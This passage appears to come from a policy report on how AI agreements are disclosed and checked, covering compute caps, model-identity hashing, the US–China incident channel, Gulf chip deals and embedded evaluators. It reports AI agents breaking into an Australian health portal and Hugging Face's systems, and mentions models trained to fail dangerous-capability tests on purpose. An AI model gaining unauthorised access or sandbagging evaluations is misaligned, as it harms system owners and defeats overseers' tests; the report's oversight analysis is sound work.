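After two years, a developer that obeyed the cap could train a model that would once have taken 9, 36, 256 or 3,600 times as much compute. The parties could lower the cap to keep the same limit on capability, but inspectors would then have to look for much smaller sites. The number of chips needed would fall from 20,000 to below the satellites' 10,000-chip limit in about eight months even at the slowest rate, and in about two months at the fastest.

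The higher rates may not last for two years, and an improvement that works for one kind of task may do little for another. A cap could also slow progress by preventing the large experiments that lead to some of these improvements. But even the lowest estimate changes the agreement a great deal. Better chips add to the problem because they fit the same compute in a smaller building.

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a set limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. One of them would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100 chips. A low limit leaves more room for efficiency gains, but it affects many more people from the start. None of these limits covers every danger, and Scher and Thiergart expect much of the risk to come from further training or heavy use of existing models.

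### Checking shared compute

A compute-sharing agreement is easier to check because the supplier owns the chips. The supplier knows how many the customer has, how long they run and how much power they use, and it can limit the connections between them. The customer can time a familiar job to check that it is getting the promised capacity.

These records set an upper limit on how much computation the customer could have done. If A rents 10,000 chips for 116 days, they can do at most 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is safely below the cap. If it rents 40,000 for the same period, they can do twice the cap, so the supplier needs to know what A was running. A may also have other chips elsewhere, so C or an auditor would have to add up A's own chips and its rentals from every supplier, and each supplier would need to say who its customers are. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten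 compare include identity checks on cloud customers.

Rules about the purpose of the work are harder to enforce. A supplier can end a contract after 100 days without reading any code, but it cannot tell from a power bill whether the customer has kept a promise not to develop cyber weapons.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

When an agreement gives a tester access to a model, the tester needs to know whether it is the same model that the developer later uses or releases.

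One way to check that a released model is the same one that was tested is to use a protected area of a chip that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change. The chip hashes the model's weights and code during testing and signs the result, then does the same after release. If the hashes match, the tester knows that the weights and code are the same without having seen either. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that this method would take one to four years to prepare. At the time, Nvidia's version worked only on single chips, while the largest models need many.

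Any change to a model's weights, even a harmless one, changes their hash. Developers often adjust a model between outside testing and release, so a mismatch between the tested and released models' hashes may be innocent. A secure record of every change would be more useful, because the tester could see how much the released model differed from the tested one.

Testers can also compare the two models' answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by patterns in one-token answers, such as the numbers a model gives most often when asked for a random one. It cites an earlier audit in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models differed from the reference version. *AEX* (2026) cites an audit of unofficial services that claimed to provide well-known models, and about 46 per cent of those tested failed an identity check. These figures are limited evidence about the large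 developers' own services, and some of the differences may come from attempts to cut running costs. But they show that the model name a service advertises is not a reliable guide to which model it runs.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that tests based only on software are unreliable at detecting subtle model substitutions. It also notes that, even without a deliberate swap, a service can change after testing while its name stays the same. The weights are only part of what users receive. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) lists other parts that can change, including the standing instructions, the tools and the documents the system can search, and proposes a separate hash for each. Comparing these hashes shows which part has changed, but the tester must run new tests to learn whether the change is dangerous.

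None of these methods would reveal a stronger model that the developer uses internally and has never submitted. A tester looking for one would need the same compute records and employee interviews as an inspector enforcing a cap.

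## What do governments' AI agreements disclose and check?

Inspectors could use most of these checks only if governments agreed to them, and by late November 2026 governments had agreed to very few. The United States and China were setting up regular talks and a channel for reporting incidents. The United States had promised AI chips to two Gulf states, and the safety institutes of about ten governments were testing models together.

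The table compares these agreements. "Not published" means only that no public text covers the point. The parties may have settled it in private or never discussed it.

| Agreement | Published text | Terms not published | Obligations | Checks | Consequences of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | A summary from each government | What counts as an incident, who gives notice, what they share | Hold more talks and set up the channel | Not published | Not published |
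| US–China pledge on military AI | None | The exact wording | Keep humans involved in military decisions | Not published | Not published |
| US–UAE chip deal | Official summaries | The full text and the security conditions | Prevent diversion of chips; finance data centres in the US | Security and reporting rules, details not published | General export law; anything further not published |
| US–Saudi chip deal | Official summaries | The full text and the security conditions | Protect American technology | Security and reporting rules, details not published | General export law; anything further not published |
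| Network of national institutes | Mission statement and test reports | None known | Voluntary cooperation | None on the members | None |

### One dialogue with two names

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. The two governments also held their first AI dialogue during that round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026).

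President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House released its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two sides would create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meet again by November and open a channel for "SI incidents". The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which President Donald Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence".

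The Chinese release describes the same arrangements but calls them an AI dialogue and a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The difference may be only stylistic, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But many researchers reserve the word for systems far more capable than any human, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident could cite the American wording and say that the system involved was not superintelligent. The term is ambiguous rather than secret, and the two governments could clarify it by agreeing on one sentence.

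### What the channel leaves open

Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Arab48 (2026), an Arabic news site, reports that the White House named no agency to run the channel and described no procedure. There was no starting date either, according to the Greek technology publication InfoCom (2026).

An older agreement on nuclear accidents is a better guide to what the channel lacks than the Cold War "red telephone", to which some people have compared it. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when radioactive material escapes, or may escape, across a border and could affect another country's safety. Each member names an authority to send and receive notices, and the convention lists what a notice should contain,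 including the time, place and nature of the accident. A neighbour that measures radiation can therefore judge whether a notice was due and whether it was complete.

Experts interviewed for Voice of America's report on the planned hotline (2026) disagreed about how to define an AI incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger for the hotline could be an AI agent getting into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that copied a ministry's files without damaging anything would count under Triolo's definition but probably not under Chan's.

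The channel would also need rules for deliberate attacks, which Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates from accidents during research. Before the summit, according to Arab48, Bessent mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by groups outside government. Neither category covers an attack by the American or Chinese government. A government is unlikely to announce its own attack, but it might want to use the channel to deny one.

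A state sometimes has good reason to report an incident even if there is no penalty for failing to. If an American company's AI agent damaged a Chinese power grid, the United States would want China to know quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. The motive is much weaker if China has not noticed the incident or cannot trace it, so the channel may work best for incidents the other side already knows about. To prove that the United States had failed to report an incident, China would have to discover it, trace it to an American system and show that American officials knew about it.

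The other side must also be willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September summaries contain no promise to respond within a given time.

Some Chinese commentators wanted stricter terms. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the arrangement should not remain a verbal promise. It called for the two governments to agree on which incidents they must report, how soon, what information they must share and what happens if one of them fails to comply. It also suggested a common scale for AI risks. A person close to the Chinese negotiators said that there had been very little time in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specific problems in November.

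### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for better coordination against AI risks and for AI to remain under human control, but mentions neither the incident channel nor military AI.

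The next session of the dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (United Daily News, 2026) reported that the two governments had confirmed the session for 27 November. It is not confirmed that the session took place or produced anything.

The most specific promise from Shenzhen concerned military AI. Bessent said in a CNBC interview on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

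Bessent also described it in several ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him on human involvement in "any military decisions", then on preventing AI from acting alone in "major military actions", and later on having a human involved before a major operation is launched. If an officer approved an air campaign and software then chose 500 targets without further review, the campaign would satisfy the narrowest version, because a human was involved in launching it. It would break the broadest version, because software made hundreds of military decisions by itself.

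Satellite images could not show who or what chose a target, because the strike would look the same either way. Investigators would need the targeting system's records, which an army has good reason to protect. Xi and President Joe Biden had made a similarly unverifiable promise in November 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the White House published that promise, so others could at least hold both governments to its wording.

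Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but the two countries have yet to agree on the terms. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when the two countries would negotiate them.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to think it can catch up, which gives both countries a reason to reveal little. He still thought talks could help each government understand the dangers. A modest communication channel could also be useful without inspections, because its purpose is to prevent misunderstandings, and an honest warning does that even if nobody can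 check the next one.

### The Australian portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal, which VOA describes as holding health data. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

Depending on when in August it found out, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to notice the breach by its agent, then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. A rule requiring a report within three days of discovery would have shortened only the second delay, and Australia would still have waited between 47 and 77 days. To shorten the wait much further, OpenAI would have had to notice the breach sooner.

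Suppose the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry and the new channel had already been working. American officials could not have sent a warning in June or July, because OpenAI did not know about the intrusion. They could have sent one in August only if OpenAI had told them promptly. If China had found the intruder first, it would have had to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or an American attack, and officials in Washington might truthfully have said they knew nothing about it.

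For this reason, Triolo thinks both governments first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. The governments could then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. The domestic threshold has to be at least as low, or a company could withhold an incident that its government has promised to report.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state agency within 15 days of discovering them. Most incidents the law covers involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, so a break-in at a health portal might not qualify. If it did, and OpenAI had learned of it in the last few days of August, the company could have waited until 10 September to report it and still met the deadline.

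The delay also makes silence harder for the other state to interpret. If China hears nothing for two months after an incident, the United States may be hiding it, or the company may not have found it yet. China could more easily check whether the United States had kept a promise to pass on a company's report within, say, 24 hours, because the report is dated. But China would still need to see the date, and it might suspect that an American company had agreed to falsify it. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information, and a report that explains how an agent escaped could teach the reader how to make another escape.

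### Chips for the Gulf

In May 2025 the United States withdrew a rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to most of the world. The rule was due to take effect that week, and its limits and security conditions were public. The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with one government at a time, and within days it announced agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

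The largest project was an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, 500 times the capacity at which satellites can reliably identify a data centre. According to the White House's summary, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. It also promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. News reports described a preliminary plan for 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42, but the official summary gave no such number.

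Saudi Arabia and the United States signed a memorandum on AI in November 2025. The White House said the memorandum would give Saudi Arabia access to American systems while protecting American technology from foreign influence. The same month, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Both had to meet what the department called rigorous security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish the details.

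Companies may have good reason to keep some of these conditions confidential, such as those on a data centre's layout or how its guards work. It would be less risky to publish how often the company must report, who may rent the chips and whether American officials can visit. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the conditions would stop a serious attempt at diversion.

Diversion can mean moving the chips or letting a forbidden customer use them where they are. Missing chips are fairly easy to detect by checking a random sample. US export officials can visit a site to do this but generally need the host government's cooperation.

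An inspector who counts chips would not notice a forbidden customer renting them, because the chips stay in the data centre. Even at the modest speed assumed in the running example, 35,000 chips would do 10²⁶ operations in 66 days. To detect this kind of diversion, the data centre's operator would have to find out who its customers really are, including who is behind a newly founded company with a large budget, even though it earns money from the customers it is supposed to investigate.

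In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed". A public rule like this makes it clearer what Gulf operators must not do, but someone still has to find out who the real customer is.

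The penalties are clearer than in the US–China agreement, because ordinary export law applies. The United States can revoke licences, fine or blacklist companies, prosecute people and stop future deliveries. If the reported plan is right, G42 would expect about 100,000 chips a year. Its first 35,000 are about a third of one year's supply, and cheating would put the rest at risk. This threat weakens as deliveries continue. American companies that have built data centres in the Gulf would also lose money if their government cut off the chips, so they would probably lobby against it.

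The United States may now be the party that wants to change the deal. On 20 November 2026, Trump said his government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to WGCU. The quoted remarks make no exception for the Gulf, where American companies were supposed to run much of the Abu Dhabi campus. If the administration applied the ban there, the UAE might accuse it of breaking the 2025 deal. Outsiders could not judge the accusation, because the published summary does not show whether the United States promised to allow the construction or only to consider licences.

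### Testing by national institutes

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of the government bodies that study and test AI models. The members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In late 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

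Its public mission statement sets out shared aims in research, testing and guidance. It does not require members to give each other access to models, share worrying results or delay releases. Members can stop taking part without breaking any published rule, and no body decides whether they have cooperated enough.

The network's joint testing is fairly open. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download, and found that small differences in method could change the results. A second exercise covered two models in ten languages. The third, in 2025, studied AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. Its organisers were more interested in how to run such tests than in ranking the models.

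Any future agreement that depends on test results will need to account for normal variation in those results. Suppose two institutes ask a model the same 200 questions, and it answers 62 per cent correctly in one country and 55 per cent in the other. If each answer is independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15 per cent of the time. Different instructions or tools could widen it. Until institutes know how much their results normally vary, they cannot treat a gap as evidence that a developer has given one of them a weaker model.

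The United States and Britain have worked together more closely than the network requires. In April 2024 they signed a memorandum on AI safety that included plans for joint testing and staff exchanges. Later that year their institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published the results. The institutes relied on access that the companies gave them under separate agreements. If a company can refuse that access, an agreement between governments to test its models achieves little.

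The institutes could also help with the US–China channel. Triolo thinks it will need technical staff, who might work in existing safety institutions. They could help diplomats decide whether an unexplained intrusion came from an AI agent and whether two reports described the same event. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing would help the two countries' staff get to know each other, but it would also trade some security for transparency. A rival that sees a detailed test for dangerous cyber skills can learn which weaknesses worry the tester most, and a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to fail them on purpose.

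## What do AI companies' agreements disclose and check?

AI companies' agreements with national institutes, investors, suppliers and one another are mostly private. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was a party to two well-known deals whose hidden terms later became public.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for measuring AI models. It did not publish the problems. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, cites the news site Ars Technica's explanation that this would stop AI companies from training on them. On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, which scored just over 25 per cent on FrontierMath. Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support, but did not mention what OpenAI had received in return.

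Epoch AI explained the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* in January 2025, after the LessWrong post had drawn attention to them. It said OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch and got permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

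More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to the benchmark, and The Decoder reports that they believed only Epoch AI would use their work. The contract only partly explains their mistake, because Epoch AI acknowledges that it could have told them an AI company was paying, as long as it did not name the company. By the test suggested earlier, this was a harmful secret, because it left the contributors mistaken about what Epoch AI had promised them.

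OpenAI had also promised not to train its models on the problems. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, called this a verbal agreement, according to Fortune (2025). The Epoch AI contractor who wrote the LessWrong post had not heard of any such promise. Without a written text, outsiders can't tell what the promise covers. A developer could keep a promise not to train on the problems and still fit its model to the test by using them to choose between two versions.

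The 50 withheld solutions allow a partial check. If a model does much better on the other 250 problems, its developer may have trained on them. But even if the two sets are equally hard, chance could plausibly explain a gap of up to roughly 13 percentage points for a model that scores about 25 per cent overall. Training that raised its score by five points would probably go unnoticed.

Besiroglu apologised, and Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they take part. Epoch AI now lists its funders with dates and amounts, including $70,000 in March 2025 from the foundation Coefficient Giving for improvements to FrontierMath. OpenAI had also commissioned a set of harder problems, and Epoch AI continued that work. The secret damaged Epoch AI's relations with its contributors more than it damaged the agreement with OpenAI.

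### The contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 in exchange for access to its technology. Under the contract, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most human work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this clause through seven years of announcements and leaks.

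The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The definition was hardly secret, since OpenAI's public charter used almost the same words, but it was vague. "Most" work could mean most jobs or most of the wages people earn, and a system that could do every office job but not repair a pipe might meet only one of those definitions.

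In 2023, the two companies agreed on a narrower test for AGI but did not publish it. Willison quotes a report by The Information, based on documents OpenAI had given investors, that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* pointed out that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

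Microsoft and OpenAI both knew this definition, so only the public was misled about the deal. OpenAI had presented the exception for AGI as a way to keep the most powerful technology out of ordinary commercial licences. Anyone who relied on the charter would have expected Microsoft's rights to end once AI outperformed most workers, but under the profit test those rights could have lasted for years after that.

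The companies could also dispute the profit test, because whether a system *could* generate $100 billion is a forecast. OpenAI had an interest in a high forecast and Microsoft in a low one. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI, according to Microsoft (2025). They also agreed that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if OpenAI achieved AGI, although its exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods could still end earlier. The companies did not publish the definition of AGI that the panel would use, and in February 2026 they announced only that it had not changed.

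Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that the payments would no longer depend on what counts as AGI. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue until 2030 regardless of technological progress. The announcement does not disclose the percentage or the cap on total payments.

The leak probably did not cause this change, since the press had reported the profit test 16 months earlier. OpenAI's desire for other partners is a better explanation. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon had planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that Microsoft hinted it might challenge their cloud deal but did not go to court.

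### Public promises with private exceptions

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments, and several more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and can rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause.

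The Seoul text is public, but it lets companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Companies are supposed to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. No outside body decides whether a company has used the exception fairly.

In March 2025, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a safety report, describing the release as experimental. A short report followed about three weeks later and a longer one after that. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. Both sides could defend their reading because the commitments set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. A rule that the report is due when the first member of the public can use the model would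 have settled the dispute, even if Google called the release experimental.

### Who can publish test results

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to major new models before and after release. It did not publish the texts, so outsiders can't see how long the institute must have with a model, which versions the companies must provide, or whether the institute may publish a result that a company dislikes. Britain has published a 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, but it states voluntary aims and does not answer these questions either.

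The public often learns about outside tests from the company that was tested. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions and release candidates of o3. It said it reports the findings of the American and British institutes and of private testers "where possible and relevant". This wording lets OpenAI decide what to include, and a tester bound by confidentiality can't point out what is missing.

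For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received access to each participating company's most capable internal model, along with private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then a public one after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. Access to internal models partly closes the gap left by testing only the models a company plans to release, but METR still depended on the companies to tell it which internal model was the most capable.

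Competitors can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and each relaxed some safeguards to allow this. According to VentureBeat, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally resisted attempts to trick them into breaking their rules. Anthropic argued that such tests work better when developers share ideas, because no single team can think of every useful scenario. It also published results unfavorable to itself, in which OpenAI's o3 looked better aligned overall than Claude Opus 4.

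A rival has the skill and the motive to find faults, but it may also use its access to improve its own products. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use, but still allowed access for safety testing. The tests covered models that anyone could already use, so they revealed few secrets and could not show what either company was running internally.

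### One page at the White House

The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 fits on one page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of controls and audits. First, the companies are to monitor their models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking or gaining unauthorized access. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems. An external auditor and each company's board provide the other two layers.

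The accord has no known secret terms. Its weakness is that nobody can enforce it, and Trump described it as self-policing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

According to CNA, officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that by the end of 2026 each company would have an internal team and an external auditor, and would announce a process for putting its controls in place. They also agreed that the companies would adopt minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and that their boards' independent committees would aim to meet by the same date to review compliance. An auditor hired in December could therefore start work before the minimum standards exist, and a board committee could review compliance with standards adopted the same day.

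Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules about who can do them, but the problem is real. If a company chooses its auditor, pays it and decides what it may see, the auditor has reason not to be too difficult.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Earlier in September, Amodei had proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's. Anthropic publicly committed to this, and Altman publicly promised that OpenAI would do the same, but there was no contract between the two companies.

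Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this kind of access. Outside testers used to see a model shortly before its release, but a dangerous model can do harm inside the company long before then. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the problem. Evaluators also need to see whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it uses a model.

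On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this access. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares some of the published terms.

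| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and ordinary conversations with staff, but not customer data, legally privileged material or details of model design | Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories but cannot block a report |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months with selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
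| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected safety tests | No published results about models used only inside OpenAI; OpenAI can request redactions |

Under its deal with Anthropic, METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This right is important because it lets readers know that something is missing and what an informed outsider thinks of the omission. Apollo Research and Transluce have similar rights to explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions.

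The OpenAI agreements put tighter limits on conversations with staff. Suppose an employee tells Apollo Research that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms that let Apollo publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI refused. If the employee is not on OpenAI's approved list, the evaluators must inform the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

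Employees with something to report may therefore avoid the evaluators. In the earlier example, there was an 87 per cent chance that at least one of 200 employees who knew about a violation would report it within a year. If only ten of them felt free to talk to the evaluators, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the terms. According to thezvi, OpenAI had accused them of sharing information improperly while working with outsiders, which could make other employees even more cautious.

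OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages, where staff are likely to discuss problems first.

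The work is also narrow. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a smaller task than the broad survey it had proposed. METR and OpenAI have not settled the scope of a second assessment. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers examine what happens inside models. thezvi compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

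Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its full findings, including those on internal models, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a problem that the public never hears about, but outsiders would have to trust it to do so.

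These terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI has not clearly broken that promise, because he gave no deadline and OpenAI calls this a first phase. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. However, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the programme to the White House accord, which asks only for independent assessment. If OpenAI uses the accord as its standard, it can meet that standard without ever giving evaluators the access Altman described.

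Short visits also limit what evaluators can learn. Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or incomplete. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the researchers described these problems themselves.

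By early December 2026, METR had been working inside Anthropic for several weeks, and Transluce was due to begin its six weeks at OpenAI. Apollo Research's four months would last until at least mid-March. The companies had therefore given some of the access they had promised, but it was too early to judge whether that access would lead to candid reports from OpenAI, or whether either company would change its plans in response to a report.

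### Why rivals avoid promising to slow down

Competition law makes it risky for rival AI companies to promise each other that they will train smaller models or delay releases, because such promises, unlike letting in an evaluator, limit what a company may build. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits, and executives can go to prison for making one. The EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements specifically mentions those that limit technical development.

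The European Commission applied this rule to carmakers in 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had technology that could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete on exceeding the legal standard. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. An AI agreement would have a better purpose, since it would hold back a dangerous product rather than a cleaner one, but it would still be an agreement between competitors to develop technology more slowly.

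Good intentions are a weak defence in American antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the law does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. Government encouragement may not help either. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices, but the court held that this gave them no immunity. By the same reasoning, the White House accord would not automatically protect six companies that used its meetings to agree on a slower pace.

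Companies can cooperate with less legal risk by sharing research on preventing accidents, developing common tests or jointly asking the government for a law that slows everyone down. Each can also decide by itself to wait, even if it expects the others to follow. EU competition law can exempt an agreement that benefits consumers if its restrictions are necessary and leave enough competition. How a court would apply these rules to an AI safety agreement is uncertain.

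This uncertainty gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A statement that everyone supports a more careful pace is legally safer than a promise by three rivals to wait 60 days after training a new model. It is also almost impossible to break, because it requires nothing specific. Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer vague promises, so they may sometimes use competition law as an excuse.

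Competition law can also prevent rivals from checking each other. If A told B and C how large its next training run would be and when it would finish, they could use this to plan their own products, and a regulator might treat the exchange as collusion. The inspector suggested earlier, which would report only whether A has kept to the cap, would reduce this risk too.

If the cap itself is illegal, C can't sue over a breach either, because courts do not enforce illegal contracts. C also might not want to publish the promise.

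Fear of the law may lead some companies to make such promises only in conversation. But regulators often treat concealment as a sign that the parties knew they were doing something wrong, so a company with a defensible safety agreement is safer disclosing it. Two US procedures offer legal protection to companies that give up some secrecy. The Justice Department lets companies ask whether it would challenge a plan, and it normally publishes the request and its answer. Companies that register a joint research project with the government face lower damages if someone later sues them, and the government publishes a notice naming the members and the project's purpose. Neither procedure guarantees approval for a cap on training.

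## When would parties to an AI agreement defect, and what terms would deter them?

AI agreements are too new for anyone to know how often the parties keep them. Military alliances have a longer record, and scholars have counted how often states kept their promises when war broke out.

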